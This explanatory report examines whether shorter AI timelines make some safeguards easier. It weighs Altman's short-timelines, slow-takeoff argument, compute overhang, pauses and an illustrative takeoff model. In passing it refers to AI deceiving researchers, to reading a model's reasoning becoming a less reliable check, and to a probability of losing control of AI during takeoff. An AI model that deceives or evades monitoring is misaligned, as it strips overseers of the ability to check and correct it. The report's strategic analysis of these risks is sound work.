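# Whether Shorter AI Timelines Make Some Safeguards Easier

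## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI timeline is the time from now until AI reaches some stated level of ability. People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe mostly hope for a long timeline, because safety research, laws and treaties take years to prepare. A smaller group argues that some safeguards would be easier to put in place if very capable AI arrived soon, while few companies can build it and few people have to agree on how to handle it.

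The best-known version of this argument is in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Altman used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans, and "takeoff" to mean the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. AGI could arrive soon or late, and the takeoff could be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination", he wrote, and would probably slow the takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less unused computing power available to exploit. A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

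The dates below are only illustrations of the four cases.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short AI timeline** | AI automates AI research in 2028 and is far beyond human experts in 2034 (Altman's safest case) | AI automates AI research in 2028 and is far beyond human experts in 2029 |
| **Long AI timeline** | AI automates AI research in 2045 and is far beyond human experts in 2051 | AI automates AI research in 2045 and is far beyond human experts in 2046 |

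A copy of the post from OpenAI's own site, stored in June 2026, does not contain the quoted passage, probably because the copy is missing the text of every footnote. The 2023 repost on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, has the passage both in the body and among the footnotes. The June 2026 copy keeps the footnote markers, but even an innocuous footnote on how OpenAI's plans had changed is missing. Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an archive entry with a copy from March 2026, has a footnote marker at the same spot. It also includes a notice, added in October 2025, in which OpenAI marks only the post's information on company structure as out of date. The quotation is therefore sound, and there is no sign that OpenAI ever withdrew it.

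### Terms

Altman measured from AGI. Unless otherwise stated, the milestone in this report is AI that can automate AI research, because such AI could speed up everything that comes after it. Developers have also begun to set dates for it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
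|---|---|---|
| AI timeline | The time from now until a stated milestone, here AI that can automate AI research | If OpenAI hits its target, the AI timeline in September 2026 was 18 months |
| Takeoff | The period between AI that automates AI research and AI far beyond human experts | Automation in 2028 and AI far beyond experts in 2030 make a two-year takeoff |
| Safeguard | Any measure meant to prevent catastrophe from AI, whether technical, organisational, legal or international | An outside audit that a model must pass before release |
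| Compute | The chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI | A hall of AI chips and its power supply |
| Compute overhang | Compute that exists, or that someone could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses for frontier AI, so that progress can jump once they do | A five-year ban on large training runs ends, and developers put five years of new chips into one model |
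| Diffusion | The spread of a capability from its first developer to rivals, to the public and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | A skill that only one company's model had in January turns up in a free download two years later |

Writers disagree most about what "takeoff" means, so two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether the takeoff is slow. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from AI that is below human level but already hugely important to AI that can do practically every cognitive task. The same report notes that the book *Superintelligence* measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term more loosely. It describes people who expect AGI very soon but are calm about it because they think AI will take very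 long to transform the real world, and it counts that as belief in a slow takeoff.

### Five arguments for a shorter timeline

Altman's two reasons are the first two on this list. The other three come from people who took up the question after him.

1. Fewer developers would have to agree. A frontier developer is an organisation able to train models at or near the best current level. Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, noted that only a handful existed and that all of them were Western. They thought the number might grow as commercial incentives strengthened, barriers to entry fell and existing companies split.

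2. Less compute overhang would be waiting. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) explains the mechanism. If the first human-level AI needs close to all the compute that the economy can supply, its developer cannot make it a hundred times larger the next month, because the chips do not exist. If the same system arrives after another decade of cheaper and more plentiful chips, the developer can.

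3. Dangerous capabilities would have spread less. One reader who commented on *Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023) listed a lower risk of misuse among the main effects of a shorter timeline. Not everyone counts diffusion as a cost. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, comes down tentatively on the other side: wide use of today's level of AI before takeoff could improve government decisions and defences against biological weapons, and its authors think those benefits outweigh the harm.

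4. Fewer people would have to decide. This is about who is in charge as well as how many companies there are. Hadshar and Lintz found it at least plausible that the developers of 2023 were unusually cautious compared with those who might replace them. On that view a short timeline leaves the decision with a small group of people who already take the risk seriously.

5. Politicians would feel more urgency. A danger two years away is easier to put before a legislature than one twenty years away, and regulation, as Hadshar and Lintz observed, often responds to events instead of anticipating them.

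All of these are worth considering, but they are so different that evidence for one does little to support the others. The second is about hardware and economics, while the fourth and fifth are guesses about how people behave under pressure.

### The opposing claim

The case against the claim is that every safeguard takes time to build, and a shorter AI timeline removes the same number of years from all of them. Each of the five arguments for the claim applies only to particular safeguards. For example, having few developers makes an agreement between companies easier, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs four more years to learn how to detect deception in a model. Safeguards that become easier still take time. Even an agreement with only three signatories needs inspectors, and someone has to hire and train them.

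Altman's post says that safety and capabilities advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work has come from its most capable models. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed a draft of the post, agreed in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the two are often connected. But he wrote that capabilities were so far ahead that, even if they stopped advancing that day, researchers would need many years to catch up on alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. If he was right, a lack of powerful models was not holding back safety research in 2023, and getting better models sooner would not make up for the missing years of alignment work.

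*Are short timelines actually bad?* adds two reasons why lost early years are hard to make up for. First, research is largely serial, with results building on earlier ones, so extra staff cannot simply replace lost time. Second, the field was young, and the number of technical safety researchers was growing by about 28% a year. At that rate, five extra years would multiply the number by about 3.4. The post also raises a doubt about this growth. If people join the field because AGI looks near, a longer timeline would slow the growth and reduce the gain.

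Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since made the same case. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

The objection has a gap because it depends on a safeguard's difficulty staying fixed, while according to all five arguments that difficulty grows with waiting. A safeguard's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works. The safeguard arrives before the danger if its lead time is shorter than the time available. Losing two years of available time therefore helps the safeguard only if its lead time falls by more than two years. That seems very unlikely for most laboratory research. It could happen for an agreement between developers, because ten companies might never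 sign an agreement that three would sign this year. So the answer can differ from safeguard to safeguard, and a general verdict on short timelines is not much use to someone choosing which safeguards to back.

### How the claim has fared since 2023

The first people to examine Altman's statement closely were sympathetic to it but did not conclude that developers should hurry. *Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agrees about the safest quadrant and rejects the idea of going back in time to prevent OpenAI's founding. It favors slowing progress at the time of writing, in 2023, but is less sure about a complete stop for five years. These positions are consistent because the post holds that takeoff had already begun, and anyone who wants a slow takeoff should want to slow progress once it starts. A commenter on the post chose the opposite corner of the table, a long timeline with a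 fast takeoff, because they saw the unsolved technical problem and the pressure to deploy unsafe models as the two largest risks.

Hadshar and Lintz then tried to write out OpenAI's case in a form Altman would recognise. They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership, and neither fully accepted the argument. Their most useful contribution was to concede that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. The case for a short timeline therefore depends on the premises that a short timeline makes a slow takeoff more likely and that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it.

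Others doubted that OpenAI believed its own argument. One reader of the Alignment Forum repost suspected it was a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway. The reader added that a short timeline helps coordination only if somebody is really trying to coordinate, whereas the release of ChatGPT had sped up the race. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete pointed out that a huge increase in the supply of chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned of a year earlier. This inconsistency is a reason to give OpenAI's endorsement of the overhang argument little weight as evidence, though it does not make the argument false.

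By late 2025 OpenAI's language had shifted. *AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, 2025) raised, as a question for study, whether "the whole field should slow development" as systems came closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Ten months later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 6 September 2026) that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". One reason he gave was that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable check on it. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared the same safety bars. He wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and he asked governments to make international coordination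 a top priority.

Pachocki did not propose that OpenAI stop. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI, and he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Kahn called this circular because it offers more powerful AI as the remedy for powerful AI. That criticism seems fair, and the practical problem is that every frontier developer can use the same argument to justify continuing.

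In September, Altman also told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other developers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. The essay proposes limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It also calls building smarter AI imperative.

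This is less of a reversal than it first appears. In the 2023 post, Altman already held that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", and that the most advanced efforts might at some point have to limit how fast their training compute grows. With AI already doing a good part of AI research, a slowdown in late 2026 would mostly lengthen the takeoff, as Altman wanted. But OpenAI has changed how it expects to get a slow takeoff. In 2023 it expected one to follow, at least in part, from AGI arriving early, when there would be little spare compute. In 2026 its leaders are asking for deliberate restraint and shared rules, and neither the 2025 post nor Pachocki's essay repeats the argument that a shorter timeline helps.

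OpenAI's conduct only partly fits the new position. In September 2026 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which The Free Press Journal reports it described as a real competitive disadvantage. But since a 2025 revision, its safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out. And within days of the November essay, Altman predicted at an Amazon conference that progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

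## Which two futures are being compared

Any claim about a shorter AI timeline compares two futures, so it needs a baseline date, a new date and a reason for the change. People often leave one of these out, and the same argument can then look strong or weak depending on what the reader fills in.

The first reason for speed in *Are short timelines actually bad?* is that a short timeline keeps China from leading, which matters because coordination within one country is much easier than between two. A commenter replied that this argument matters if the baseline is 30 years, but not so much if it is 10. In 30 years China could build its own advanced chip industry and overtake American developers, and moving AI's arrival from year 30 to year 10 removes most of the time it would have to do so. Moving arrival from year 10 to year 2 removes much less of that time, because American companies started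 out several years ahead, by another commenter's 2023 estimate.

That reply probably goes a little too far. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes three scenarios for fully automated AI research. If it arrives by the end of 2027, an American company very likely gets there first. If it arrives by 2035, there is a substantial chance that China leads, and if it arrives by 2045, the odds are about even. On those guesses, shortening the timeline from ten years to two still lowers the chance that China leads.

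The costs depend on the baseline even more. Suppose an inspection system for data centres takes five years to build.

| | Arrival moves from year 30 to year 10 | Arrival moves from year 10 to year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| China's chance to take the lead | Falls a lot | Falls somewhat |
| Inspection system that takes five years | Still ready, with five years to spare | Three years late |

The first change removes 20 years without harming this safeguard, while the second removes only eight and ruins it. If OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is even roughly right, today's choice looks much more like the second column. For someone who expects such AI around 2050, the choice still looks like the first column.

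### Learning that AI will come soon, and making it come sooner

Shorter AI timelines raise two different questions: what people should expect if they learn that AI will come soon, and what would happen if somebody made it come sooner. Similarly, hospital patients who go home early mostly recover well because they were less ill to begin with, so hearing that a friend is coming home early is good news. But a hospital that sent everyone home early would do harm.

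Mixing them up makes Altman and Forethought seem to contradict each other. Altman thinks short timelines favour a slow takeoff because less unused compute will have accumulated, while Forethought thinks long timelines do. The simpler of Forethought's two reasons is that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, AI takes a long time to arrive and then a long time to get much better.

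The other reason is about feedback loops. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or speed up chip production. The software loop is the fastest, since nobody has to build a factory to try out new code. It will probably also be the first loop that AI automates. If it is powerful enough alone, takeoff starts early and goes fast. If it isn't, takeoff has to wait for chip design and chip production, so it starts later and moves at their pace. A footnote in *Not all short timelines are created equal* likewise links a slower takeoff to a first milestone that is probably further away.

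Both of Forethought's reasons treat the arrival date as evidence of how hard the problem is. Altman's reason takes the difficulty as given and considers what a delay would cause. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* distinguished two ways AI could take ten years. Developers could keep working and finish in year ten, or they could stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Only in the second case would chips improve for a decade without anyone using them for frontier AI.

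With some invented numbers, both claims can be true together.

| | Developers keep working | Developers stop for five years while chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| **The task is easy** | AI arrives in year 5, takeoff lasts 12 months | AI arrives in year 9, takeoff lasts 8 months |
| **The task is hard** | AI arrives in year 20, takeoff lasts 60 months | AI arrives in year 23, takeoff lasts 50 months |

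Within each row, earlier arrival goes with a slower takeoff, as Altman says, but down each column a slower takeoff goes with later arrival, as Forethought says. Nobody knows which row describes the real world, though an early arrival would be evidence for the top one.

So Altman's argument counts against stopping and restarting, but it is no reassurance to someone who has just learned that AI will arrive in 2028. If Forethought is right, that person should expect a faster takeoff than they did before. Forethought's reasoning seems sound, but nobody has observed a takeoff, and Forethought calls its own note rough.

 

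The commenter who separated the two ten-year timelines also doubted Altman's premise. If AI arrives very soon, developers will not yet have pushed their use of compute to the limit, so they could still have a lot more to add. Whether they do depends on why AI came soon.

### Three causes of a shorter timeline

Developers can make AI arrive sooner by spending more or finding better algorithms. AI can also arrive sooner than expected without anyone speeding it up, because building it was easier than people thought.

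Altman's argument fits best when greater spending is the cause of shorter timelines. Another commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* pointed out that wanting a smooth takeoff is a reason to favor faster progress only insofar as greater spending drives that progress. Large early spending uses chips that would otherwise sit idle. The same commenter noted that someone can accept this and still try to lengthen timelines in other ways, such as by getting developers to publish less.

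*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* comes to the opposite conclusion, which surprised its author. The model adds up three terms:

capability = log(spending on training) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed threshold, so if spending supplies one more factor of ten, hardware and software together need to supply one fewer. The improvements that weren't needed remain to be found when takeoff starts, and AI researchers can then find them quickly.

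After training an AI system, a developer can also use the same computers to run many copies of it. In the model, a hundredfold increase in spending allows about ten times as many copies. Because the copies partly duplicate each other's work, research speeds up by a factor of only about 3.2, the square root of ten.

The author then made developers use up the room for extra investment three times as fast before takeoff. The peak speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten per year with only the first effect, and from 24 to 52 with both. The author chose some of the parameters arbitrarily and calls the values illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. The trade-off is the useful part because it follows from the fixed threshold and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

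The model has a gap where Altman's argument applies. It treats the room for extra spending as fixed, but a commenter objected that this room doubles every couple of years as the world buys more AI chips. Spending early gives it less time to grow. The author replied that they would see whether they could correct this. Until someone does, the model cannot show that more spending makes takeoff faster overall.

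The effect of early spending also depends on the baseline. If spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, spending early doesn't change the peak speed in the model, and it gives people longer to study capable AI models.

Better algorithms have the reverse effects. Developers reach the threshold with fewer chips, so more compute is left over, but they have also used up more of the possible software improvements. Whether unused compute or unused software improvements are more dangerous depends on how fast a developer could exploit them. New compute comes slowly because the largest data centres take years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Software has no such delay, so unused software improvements look more dangerous than chips that nobody has made yet. This reasoning doesn't apply to chips already in data centres,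 because their owner can reassign them quickly.

For this reason *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* favours some work on algorithms, especially software that gets more out of an existing model at a high running cost. The author suggests that having 10 expensive AI researchers in 2029 might be safer than having 10,000 cheap ones in 2030. The author also thinks a strong open-source community could slow takeoff, because people without huge budgets work on efficiency. This is at odds with the argument that less diffusion is safer, so two of the five arguments for a shorter timeline can conflict.

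If the task turns out to be easier, no one has used anything up early. Developers own more compute than they need, and more organisations can do the same work.

| Argument for a shorter timeline | More spending | Better algorithms | The task is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | Survives while the cost keeps others out | Weaker, because cheaper training lets others in | Weaker, for the same reason |
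| Less compute overhang | Survives for compute, but more software improvements remain | Fails for compute, but fewer software improvements remain | Fails |
| Less diffusion | Survives while copying is expensive | Survives only while the methods stay secret | Weaker, because rivals can repeat the work |
| Fewer people decide | Survives while few can pay | Weaker if newcomers catch up | Weaker if newcomers catch up |
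| More political urgency | Survives if politicians notice | Survives if politicians notice | Survives if politicians believe it |

More spending preserves the most arguments. It is also the cause whose effect on takeoff is most in dispute.

### What a month is worth

Even if a shorter timeline slows the takeoff, it leaves less time beforehand, so the trade makes sense only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it.

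For safety research, the reason is that people can experiment on the systems they worry about, or on close predecessors. *Are short timelines actually bad?* treats time spent demonstrating dangers and testing solutions as far more valuable than time spent thinking at a whiteboard. Forethought adds that a slower takeoff makes it more likely that institutions can use human-level AI for safety research while they still control the AI.

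A government that has seen a very powerful system has a better idea of what to regulate, but it still needs months or years to draft, pass and enforce a law. That time is useful only if it falls between the first clear warning and the worst danger.

Altman's post argues that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and downsides of AI for themselves and adjust while the stakes are relatively low. *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a more extreme case, in which slowing down gives people a year or two with the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives.

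These reasons are good, but the gap between the two kinds of month has narrowed. *Are short timelines actually bad?* observed in 2023 that models at the level of GPT-3 were already good enough for experiments on deception, and that some research into how models work needed only a laptop. Today's models are far more capable, so researchers are no longer limited to theory in the months before takeoff. Within a takeoff, a month just before the serious danger is worth more than one near the start, and a month that developers spend racing each other may be worth very little.

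A reader of the 2023 essay that reconstructed OpenAI's case suggested a way to weigh time gained now against time lost during takeoff. Suppose developers pause work on algorithms for six months while chips keep improving. If algorithms and chips contribute about equally to progress, half of the missed progress can be made up as soon as the pause ends. The pause therefore gains six months now and loses three during takeoff. If a month during takeoff counts *r* times as much as a month now, the pause breaks even when 6 = 3*r*, so *r* = 2.

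| Value of a month during takeoff (*r*) | Gain from the pause | Loss from the pause | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | −6 |

Speeding up reverses the signs, so giving up six months now to gain three later helps only if *r* is above 2. Another reader in that discussion guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as earlier time, which would make speeding up worthwhile for that safeguard. For an inspection system that takes five years to build, *r* could easily be below 1, because three extra months at the end would not help if the system were still years from completion.

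The three-month loss is as uncertain as *r*. If chips contribute only a third of progress, the pause loses two months and the break-even value of *r* rises to 3. If chip production stops as well, the pause loses nothing. *r* also matters only if the lost months fall within the takeoff, which they might if AI is two years away. If AI is ten years away, developers would probably use up the extra chips long before takeoff, and the pause would give up three ordinary months to gain six. The case for speeding up is therefore strongest close to takeoff, when there is the least time left to give up.

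### Whether anyone can choose a slow takeoff

One objection to the whole argument is that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so OpenAI can make AI arrive sooner but can't choose a slow takeoff.

One reader replied in the same 2023 discussion that a company can still choose the policy that does best across the possible worlds. The reader imagined two worlds and made up chances of human survival for each. In a world where technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, the chance is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In a world where overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

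The method is right, but the conclusion depends on the inputs. If restraint in the first world gave a 50% chance instead of 1%, that world's average would be 27.5%, higher than the second world's. The jump from 5% to 50% also assumes that acceleration slows the takeoff, which is doubtful when the acceleration comes from more spending.

A better reply is that technology limits how fast a takeoff can go, but people can choose to go slower. A commenter on *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* made this point, adding that a pause and strong coordination might help secure that control over the pace. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a developer can stop for a while, though not that all developers would. But this reply weakens the case for a short timeline, because if developers can slow a takeoff on purpose, they don't need AI to arrive early to get a slow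 one. Early arrival then helps only if it makes a deliberate slowdown easier to agree on.

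## How much unused computing power is waiting

The overhang argument starts from the fact that chip factories keep running whether or not anyone is training frontier AI. As an invented example, suppose the first AI able to automate AI research needs a million chips, and its developer can get two million that year. The developer can double the AI's compute at once, but must then wait for factories to make more chips. Now suppose developers had first stopped work for five years while the number of available chips doubled annually. The same AI would still need a million chips, but its developer could get 64 million.

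Adding chips speeds up research less than proportionally. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the first developer, which can double its compute, can jump to about 1.4 times its old speed, and the second, which can increase its compute 64-fold, can jump to 8 times. Altman wanted to avoid the second, larger jump.

People use "overhang" for three different reserves, and a developer can draw on them at very different speeds.

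| Reserve | Example | How fast a developer can use it | What a pause in frontier training does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused money | Cash that a developer has not yet spent on chips | A year or more, because someone has to make and install the chips | It grows if AI products keep selling |
| Unused chips | Chips that serve customers or belong to another company | Days to months | It grows as new chips arrive |
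| Unused algorithmic improvements | An undiscovered training method that needs a tenth of the compute | As fast as human or AI researchers can find them | It stays the same size unless people outside the pause keep looking |

Algorithmic improvements have the same effect as adding compute, because a method that halves the compute a task needs lets the same chips do twice as much of it.

They could also run out much faster. In an example from the Open Philanthropy report on takeoff, a developer that has just trained human-level AI can run 100 million copies as software researchers on a tenth of the computers it used for training. Doubling the efficiency of AI software might by then take 4 million researcher-years, which the copies could complete in about a month. The example is optimistic about the copies' speed, since it leaves out the chips they would need for experiments.

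### Gan's takeoff model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled the hardware part of the argument mathematically. Several papers from October and November 2026 share one model. Gan (2026) uses it in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to examine who should give up compute for safety research. In the model, takeoff begins when AI automates machine learning engineering, a slightly lower bar than automating all AI research. It ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, written *F*, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and *t* is the number of months since takeoff began.

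The model has three working parts:

compute: K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

speed of progress: dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K(t))

productivity of research: φ(F) = θ × 10^F

The first line means that compute doubles every six months. In the second, *x* is the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable. At full speed this is 50%, while customers get 45% and safety research 5%. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. The third line covers AI's help with its own development. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Gan sets the constant θ so that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months.

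Progress speeds up sharply near the end. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and only about three more to cover the rest.

Getting from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 takes the same total research effort, however a developer spreads it out. The square root of compute doubles every 12 months, so the effort a full-speed developer has put in by month *t* is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. That developer finishes at month 18, when this expression equals 1.83. A developer on any other schedule finishes when its effort reaches the same 1.83. The tenfold rise in productivity affects which months see the most progress, but isn't needed to calculate the end date.

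The inputs are assumptions and illustrative values, not measurements of takeoff. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the square root, the tenfold rise and the division of compute, and calls the six-month doubling illustrative. Other values are easy to defend. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The decimals below make the mechanism easy to check, but they are not forecasts.

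### Three changes to the schedule

Suppose first that a developer halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, for the whole of takeoff. At any given date and level of capability, research then runs at 1/√2, or 71%, of its former speed. The developer finishes when

0.71 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

which gives *T* = 22.1 months. If compute did not grow, the same cut would stretch takeoff to 18 × √2 = 25.5 months. Growing compute cancels almost half of the delay, because a slower developer reaches the later levels with more chips.

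Next, suppose that the developer does no capability research for the first 12 months and then resumes with its usual 50% share. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for such a pause but no end date, so the figures here are arithmetic from the formula. By month 12 compute has quadrupled. Effort counts only from then on:

2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83

So 2^(*T*/12) is 3.83 and *T* is 23.2 months. A 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about 5.2 months, and the takeoff after the pause lasts about 11.2 months instead of 18.

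An earlier start works the other way. Gan does not work out this case, so it too is arithmetic from the model. Better algorithms bring the first milestone forward by 12 months, but chips arrive on the old calendar, so takeoff begins with a quarter of the compute. Research at each later level of capability is no more productive than before. Effort now counts from month −12:

2^(T/12) − 2^(−12/12) = 1.83

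This time 2^(T/12) is 2.33 and *T* is 14.6. Takeoff lasts about 26.6 months and ends only 3.4 months earlier than it would have.

These results depend on how fast compute grows. The table shows the same cases with slower growth, with θ adjusted so that takeoff at full speed still lasts 18 months. Gan reports the 18 months, the 22.1 and the delay used to calculate the 25.5. The other figures are calculated from the equations.

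| Length of takeoff in months | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Half the research share | 22.1 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| What remains after a 12-month pause | 11.2 | 13.6 | 18 |
| Start 12 months earlier | 26.6 | 23.4 | 18 |

So the model supports the direction of Altman's claim. If takeoff starts a year earlier, there are 12 fewer months before it, but takeoff lasts 8.6 months longer. That trade is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth more than 1.4 times as much as a month before it. The threshold was higher, at 2 times, in the earlier example of a six-month pause.

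But this result depends heavily on the assumption about later productivity. An algorithm good enough to bring the first milestone forward by a year would probably also make later research more efficient. If it doubled research productivity throughout takeoff, that would exactly cancel the effect of starting with a quarter of the compute, and takeoff would again last 18 months. If it more than doubled productivity, starting early would make takeoff shorter.

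### The speed after a pause

The 11.2-month takeoff makes a pause look worse than it is. In the model, the one-year pause comes after the first milestone, so safety researchers can spend it studying AI that can automate machine learning engineering. They have 23.2 months between the first milestone and the second, compared with 18 without a pause. A one-year pause just before the first milestone would leave the same 11.2 months of takeoff, but researchers would spend the extra year with weaker AI, so if a pause is going to build up an overhang anyway, it is better to pause after the milestone.

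The drawback of the pause is faster progress afterward. By Gan's equations, the second half of the capability range takes 2.9 months at full speed and 2.1 months after the pause. Anyone trying to test new models or alert a government would have over a quarter less time in the most dangerous stretch.

Gan nevertheless finds that an early pause lowers risk, even if safety research achieves nothing during it. The scenario starts from a 75% probability of losing control of AI during a full-speed takeoff, again a judgement by the AI Futures Project. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that probability by 4.7 percentage points. The risk falls because the AI that exists during the pause is not very dangerous yet, and the developer afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer waits with a dangerous model in use.

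The calculation should not reassure anyone who worries about overhang, because it assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how big the step is and not on how quickly the developer takes it. People with this worry think that speed makes each step more dangerous, since there is less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Gan acknowledges that if they are right, catching up after a pause could add risk.

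A developer also doesn't have to use the overhang for capability research. After a one-year pause, it can follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. In Gan's scenario, a year of intensive safety research followed by the original schedule leaves a 15% probability of catastrophe. If a similar pause starts at month 1.5 and the developer then resumes with its full research share, the probability is 20%. Nearly all of the fall from 75% comes from the assumption that safety research is very productive, so the five-percentage-point difference is more relevant here than either total.

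Holding chips back like this would need a rule that outlasts the pause, since a developer with rivals close behind would be tempted to use all its chips. Growing compute is also a problem for a pause between states, because it lets a state that cheats catch up sooner (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

### Whether spending could jump after an early arrival

In Gan's model, compute grows on a fixed schedule, regardless of what developers do or when AI arrives. But that schedule could change. As the previous section mentioned, a commenter doubted Altman's premise on the grounds that developers would still have plenty of room to increase spending if AI arrived early. Success would attract the money to do so, and on this view an early arrival leaves the largest overhang.

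The same commenter later noticed that people were using "overhang" in two ways. Some meant the room to buy more compute, and early arrival leaves plenty of that. Others meant the gap between the compute used to build the first system and the much smaller amount an efficient design would need. The commenter thought early arrival clearly makes this second gap smaller. Altman's critics and defenders were therefore partly arguing about different things.

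In Gan's model, a takeoff that starts a year early has a quarter of the compute, so a developer would need to quadruple its compute on the first day to bring takeoff back to 18 months. That seems out of reach for a developer that has to order chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic described buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If the fourfold increase arrives 15 months into takeoff, takeoff still lasts about 21.8 months (again calculated from the model). The extra spending therefore removes a little over half of the time that the early start added to takeoff.

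A government that pooled the chips already running in several companies' data centres might quadruple the leading developer's compute in weeks, which would eliminate the benefit of an early start.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* raises a similar worry about software. It treats a pause in software research much like early spending, because both leave more algorithmic improvements unused when takeoff starts. Its author also made investment grow faster in Open Philanthropy's takeoff model and saw a faster peak there too, but says this is not enough to show that the simpler model is right.

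The two models disagree less than they seem to, because the toy model measures the highest speed during takeoff, while the cases above measure its length. The toy model's author also accepts that takeoff could be slower if AI happens to arrive early, since developers would have trained it on smaller computers and could run fewer copies at first, but warns against treating this as a reason to hurry. Gan's model has no separate stock of undiscovered algorithms, so it would miss a burst of software progress that needed few extra chips. If most progress in takeoff comes from software, 26.6 months is too optimistic.

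There is some historical evidence against the idea that faster progress now means slower progress later. One researcher in a 2023 debate had looked for this pattern in data on AI and other technologies, and found that a large advance did not seem to change the rate of progress that followed. This is weak evidence, because the work was preliminary and unpublished, the dataset was small, and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics.

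### Spare capacity in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts before its stock market listing, so outsiders can now estimate the reserves of at least one frontier developer. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The second-quarter cost was 300% higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A fourfold rise in a year means a doubling every six months, the rate in Gan's model.

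That is growth in spending, though, and compute may have grown at a different rate. It grew faster than spending if newer chips do more work per dollar, and more slowly if shortages pushed prices up. Anthropic was also growing unusually fast. Gan calls its spending a fast case, and the middle column of the table may be closer for a more typical developer.

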